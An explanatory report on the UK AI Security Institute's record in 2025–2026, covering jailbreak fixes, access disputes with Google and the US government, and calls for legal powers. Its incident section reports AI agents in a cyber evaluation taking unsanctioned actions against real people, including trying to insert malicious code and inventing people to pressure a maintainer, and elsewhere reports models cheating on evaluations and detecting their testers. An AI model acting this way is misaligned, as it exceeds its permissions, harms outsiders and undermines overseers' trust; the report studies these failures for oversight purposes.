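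The institute's staff attributed the 40-fold rise to extra layers of protection that companies had added, naming techniques from OpenAI and Anthropic, and to greater effort at finding and quickly repairing universal jailbreaks. They did not claim the rise as the institute's own achievement. They also found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, and concluded that resistance depended mainly on how much a company invested in its defences.

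The institute had spent months helping two companies find and fix universal jailbreaks, so it may well have contributed. But because the models are unnamed, outsiders cannot check whether the institute had helped strengthen Model B.

### From fixing flaws to shaping releases

A week later, the institute's director, Adam Beaumont, made a stronger claim in *Our 2025 year in review*: "We uncovered and helped fix critical vulnerabilities" (Beaumont, 2025). He said that work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards had revealed "dozens" of them. The companies' September accounts broadly support this, but Beaumont did not say how many the companies had fixed or what made a vulnerability critical. He also cited 62,000 vulnerabilities from an exercise with Gray Swan, without saying what any company had done about them.

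Under the heading "We tested more frontier AI systems than ever before", Beaumont gave a total of more than 30 models, counted from 2023. The institute had reported 16 in November 2024, so it added at least 15 in the next 13 months, about the same pace as in its first year. As before, the total does not separate tests before release from tests afterwards.

The UK government made the boldest claim in its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), which says that the institute's work "helps companies make risk-aware deployment decisions". The institute had avoided claims about companies' decisions since 2023, and the factsheet gives no example of such a decision. Beaumont's review gives none either, and the companies had described repairs without mentioning any effect on a launch.

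GPT-5 comes closest to being an example. OpenAI knew from the institute that a skilled enough attacker could get past all its protections, weighed that against the chance of catching the attacker, and went ahead with the release. The decision was aware of the risk in a literal sense, but there is no sign that the finding changed it. Officials may have had cases in mind that they could not publish, but that would mean they gave readers the least evidence for their most important claim.

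Ministers later returned to a claim that was easier to defend. In April 2026 Narayan told an MP that the institute's findings "lead to tangible changes to AI models before deployment", according to Parallel Parliament. He gave no example. The seven attacks on ChatGPT Agent would have been a good one, with the minor qualification that the fixes OpenAI described were mostly to the filters and enforcement around the model rather than to the model itself.

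### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The repairs of 2025 all involved companies that had chosen to cooperate closely. Google DeepMind provided the year's main counter-example.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called it "experimental", but soon offered it to all its free users. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google's spokesperson did not address a reporter's question about whether the British or American institute had tested the model. Google published its first safety document for the model on 16 April. On 28 April it added a mention of outside testers without naming them, according to the timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the activist group PauseAI.

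The lawmakers based their August complaint on commitments Google had signed in Seoul. In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), they cited a promise to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in testing. They asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to state who had tested each release and when.

Google rejected the accusation. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was fulfilling its commitments and that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI". This seems to contradict Google's statement to TIME that the institute had received the model only after release.

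The two statements are compatible if an experimental release counts as part of development, which was the reason Google's head of product for Gemini gave in April for the missing report. The lawmakers considered the model deployed once anyone could use it. Their case was stronger on disclosure, because Google took five months to say whether the institute had tested the model. Google's case was easier to defend on timing, because the commitments ask companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Under either definition of deployment, the institute's findings could not have led to a fix before the public had the model.

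In July, the government minister Feryal Clark was asked whether Google had complied. She replied that she expected signatories "to stand by their agreements" and welcomed a recent safety framework from the company, but did not say whether it had complied, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). The institute must have known when it received the model, but the public learned this from Google, through a journalist.

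The dispute did not damage the institute's relations with Google DeepMind. In December 2025 the company extended its work with the institute from testing to joint research, including ways to monitor a model's reasoning. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, wrote that the company had worked with the institute since November 2023 to test its "most capable models", and did not mention the dispute. Two months later, a minister told the House of Lords, in an answer recorded by Parallel Parliament, that Google DeepMind would provide "priority technical access" to its frontier models, similar to what Sunak had announced in 2023.

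## 2026: interrupted access, a testing incident and advice to developers

Most of the institute's claims in 2026 were about access, testing and findings. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, its parent department's annual report for 2025–26 credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities while evaluating models before release. This claim about findings is clearer about timing than the institute's running totals of models tested. But Beaumont had already spoken of "dozens" in December 2025, so the two counts may overlap.

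In the spring the institute published evaluations of the cyber skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It reported that Mythos Preview was significantly better than earlier models at simulated attacks with many steps, and that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish. Both findings concern capabilities, which a developer cannot patch as it would a jailbreak, so the natural response would be to restrict who gets the model. In summarising the evaluations, the institute did not say that either had led to such restrictions.

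According to Westminster Brief, the government told Parliament that the institute had "engaged with all the frontier companies prior to the deployment of models", including Mythos. This is a claim about access, and "engaged" is the same vague word Hogarth used in 2024. The agreement with Microsoft, announced on 5 May, also concerns access. It covers future work on evaluating dangerous capabilities, testing safeguards and studying how society can withstand AI risks. At Bletchley two and a half years earlier, Microsoft had endorsed government testing.

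In February, two months after the 40-fold figure, AISI also introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This made the previous year's good news about safeguards less reassuring, because the hours a human expert needs to find a jailbreak matter less if software can do the searching.

### The US request to withhold models

By July the US administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The policy affected the institute in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it access and announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Henry de Zoete, by then the institute's director, publicly acknowledged that it lacked access.

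On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The US government wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models. A senior official told Politico that this was "because they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model.

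It is less clear what each company held back. Stan named only Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported a second refusal by Anthropic within a month, apparently referring to Opus 5.5. Neither company would comment, so nobody has confirmed that OpenAI withheld anything.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was longer for Anthropic's models because the company had withheld Mythos 5.1 before Politico's story appeared.

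Early access resumed, at least with Anthropic. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, was based on the institute's "pre-deployment testing". The models tested included a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Anthropic released that model on 9 November, so the testers must have had it within about four weeks of the reversal. The institute also reported on a model code-named DERWENT without disclosing who made it.

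The institute had always needed the companies' consent, and the episode showed that it also needed the US government's. The Bletchley statement had hinted at this in 2023. Anthropic had worked closely with the institute's testers in 2025, but the institute still lost access once the White House objected.

Anthropic also released Mythos 5.1 on its own schedule, without the institute's test, so the company considered a British evaluation useful but did not make it a condition of release. This is the year's clearest evidence on the strongest kind of claim about the institute's influence, and it counts against the institute.

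AISI can do some of its work without anyone's permission. It can test open-weight models, which anyone can download, and it found that recent ones matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. On 28 September, during the interruption, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The institute can keep publishing such findings without early access, but it cannot help a developer fix a model's flaws before release if it has not seen the model.

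### The incident in the July cyber evaluation

The institute had meanwhile suffered a serious failure of its own. On 25 July its staff began testing seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where AI agents practise attacks. AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* (2026) that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

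In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer who had to approve it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

Staff had deliberately given the agents internet access, so the agents had not broken out of a sealed environment. Staff had also switched off the developers' filters to measure what the models could do at full strength. They had not told the agents what was off limits online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as impossible without going outside its bounds, but agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake.

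The security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and contained the activity within about an hour. The team relied on general monitoring because nobody had built a system to watch this evaluation as it ran. The institute admitted that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

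OpenAI (2026) published its own account of the incident on 4 August. The institute had told the company only the day before, six days after detecting the incident. OpenAI agreed with the institute's version of events and added that its model's two actions, which involved outside accounts and services, were unnecessary for the task. It also disclosed a separate incident at Irregular, a commercial testing firm, where a configuration error had connected models to the internet.

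The institute said it would now require a positive reason for internet access in each evaluation. It promised monitoring that could block an agent's actions as they happened, checks that the agent could solve each task by the intended route, and an audit of past evaluations. It also planned an independent review by METR. On 1 October it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

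OpenAI promised to review its rules for outside testers, including how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards and how quickly testers must report an incident. The institute helped bring about this review, but through its own mistake. The review could also lead OpenAI to restrict testing with lowered safeguards, which was part of the access that made the institute's 2025 findings possible.

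Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". According to Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*, the incident showed how lax safeguards around agent testing were. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the companies' products. The institute's admission of its own errors makes that hard to believe.

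The timing is the most damaging detail for a body that advises developers on safe practice. On 21 July, four days before the evaluation began, AISI had reported finding cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In April it had described an agent that worked out, from inside a sandbox, which organisation was testing it. The institute knew that agents looked for routes their operators had not intended, yet it gave them open internet access without live monitoring. A developer that the institute urges to monitor its agents more closely could fairly raise this.

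In the institute's favour, its own staff caught the problem, and it published the figures and causes within about a week. Its researchers then repeated the evaluation in simulation, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. The researchers therefore advised evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model seems to think it is in a test. Anthropic did its own analysis, according to AISI (2026).

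The incident weakens the institute's standing as an example of good practice more than its standing as an expert. Few organisations have studied this kind of failure so closely, and OpenAI said it looked forward to continuing the collaboration.

### Advice on best practice

On 12 October, the day after the Telegraph reported the American reversal, AISI published "Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development". AISI said the document gave its view of which technical practices frontier developers most urgently need and how it would work "with industry and others to develop them". *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) described it as guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate their models.

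The title begins with "Towards", and the institute proposed to develop the practices jointly, so they were a starting point rather than a finished standard against which companies could be judged. The institute would have to promote them through cooperation, the same way it had obtained access.

Advice of this kind could have a wider effect than a single test. A patch fixes one flaw in one product, but a developer that adopts a new way of monitoring its agents will probably apply it to every later model. The effect of advice is also harder to trace, because developers already write their own safety procedures and read one another's. To credit the institute, a company would have to name a practice it adopted because of this advice.

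Over the next two weeks, the institute did not announce any company doing so. Seven weeks after publication, ministers were still asking companies to work with the institute on new standards, which suggests that adoption was limited. By then, the institute was due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

### The letter to the Prime Minister

The institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The next day, Burnham read two passages of it to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

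In the first passage, the directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far this would go and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. In the second, they wrote that on the current course capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they again stressed their uncertainty. They also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

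The institute may have helped companies fix dozens of flaws, as it claimed earlier, but these warnings suggest it still believes the overall problem is growing faster than anyone's ability to deal with it.

The letter had a quick effect on the government. Burnham quoted it within a day, called for developers to be open about risks and let independent experts check their work, and announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. The institute shares the credit for this response, because Burnham told MPs that he was also drawing on conversations with the companies, some of whose people had told him that governments needed to intervene. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

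Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked Burnham whether the companies would accept such principles in practice. Byrne said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that the companies themselves were becoming worried about the lack of guardrails.

### The argument over legal powers

The main argument for keeping the arrangement voluntary is that it has produced good access, as when OpenAI worked closely with the testers for months in 2025. A law could force a company to hand over a model, but it could not easily make the company's engineers that helpful to people trying to break it, and a company that resented the order might provide only the minimum. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grew.

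Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider the institute "highly effective" but think it can no longer take privileged access for granted. They suggest that it become less dependent on early access by supporting British testing firms, promoting Inspect as an industry standard, and building up research in neglected areas such as identifying AI agents and tracing what they do.

MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee want new legislation. They agree that voluntary cooperation made the institute's "invaluable work" possible, and want to protect it. But they list ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of a statutory power to obtain models, a duty to report incidents, and a power to restrict or halt a release. A power to restrict or halt releases would change the institute's position most, because its findings could then support an order to do so.

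In a House of Lords debate on 4 June, a peer had also called for principles on AI to have a statutory footing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026). The peer quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, which considered the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes".

However, a British access law might not have prevented the interruption in September. The committee acknowledges that firms based in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but this would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations. For other models, a company facing a British order that conflicted with a White House request could leave the British market until the two governments agreed.

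The promised legislation had not arrived by the end of November. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* had described a bill the government was drafting on the public-safety risks of frontier AI, but the committee found in November 2026 that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. When Burnham responded to the directors' letter, the Prime Minister's Office named only the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which toughens security rules for essential services and data centres and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. His office also pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It did not mention a right for the institute to see models before release. The proposed clause on inspecting AI companies would come closer to such a right.
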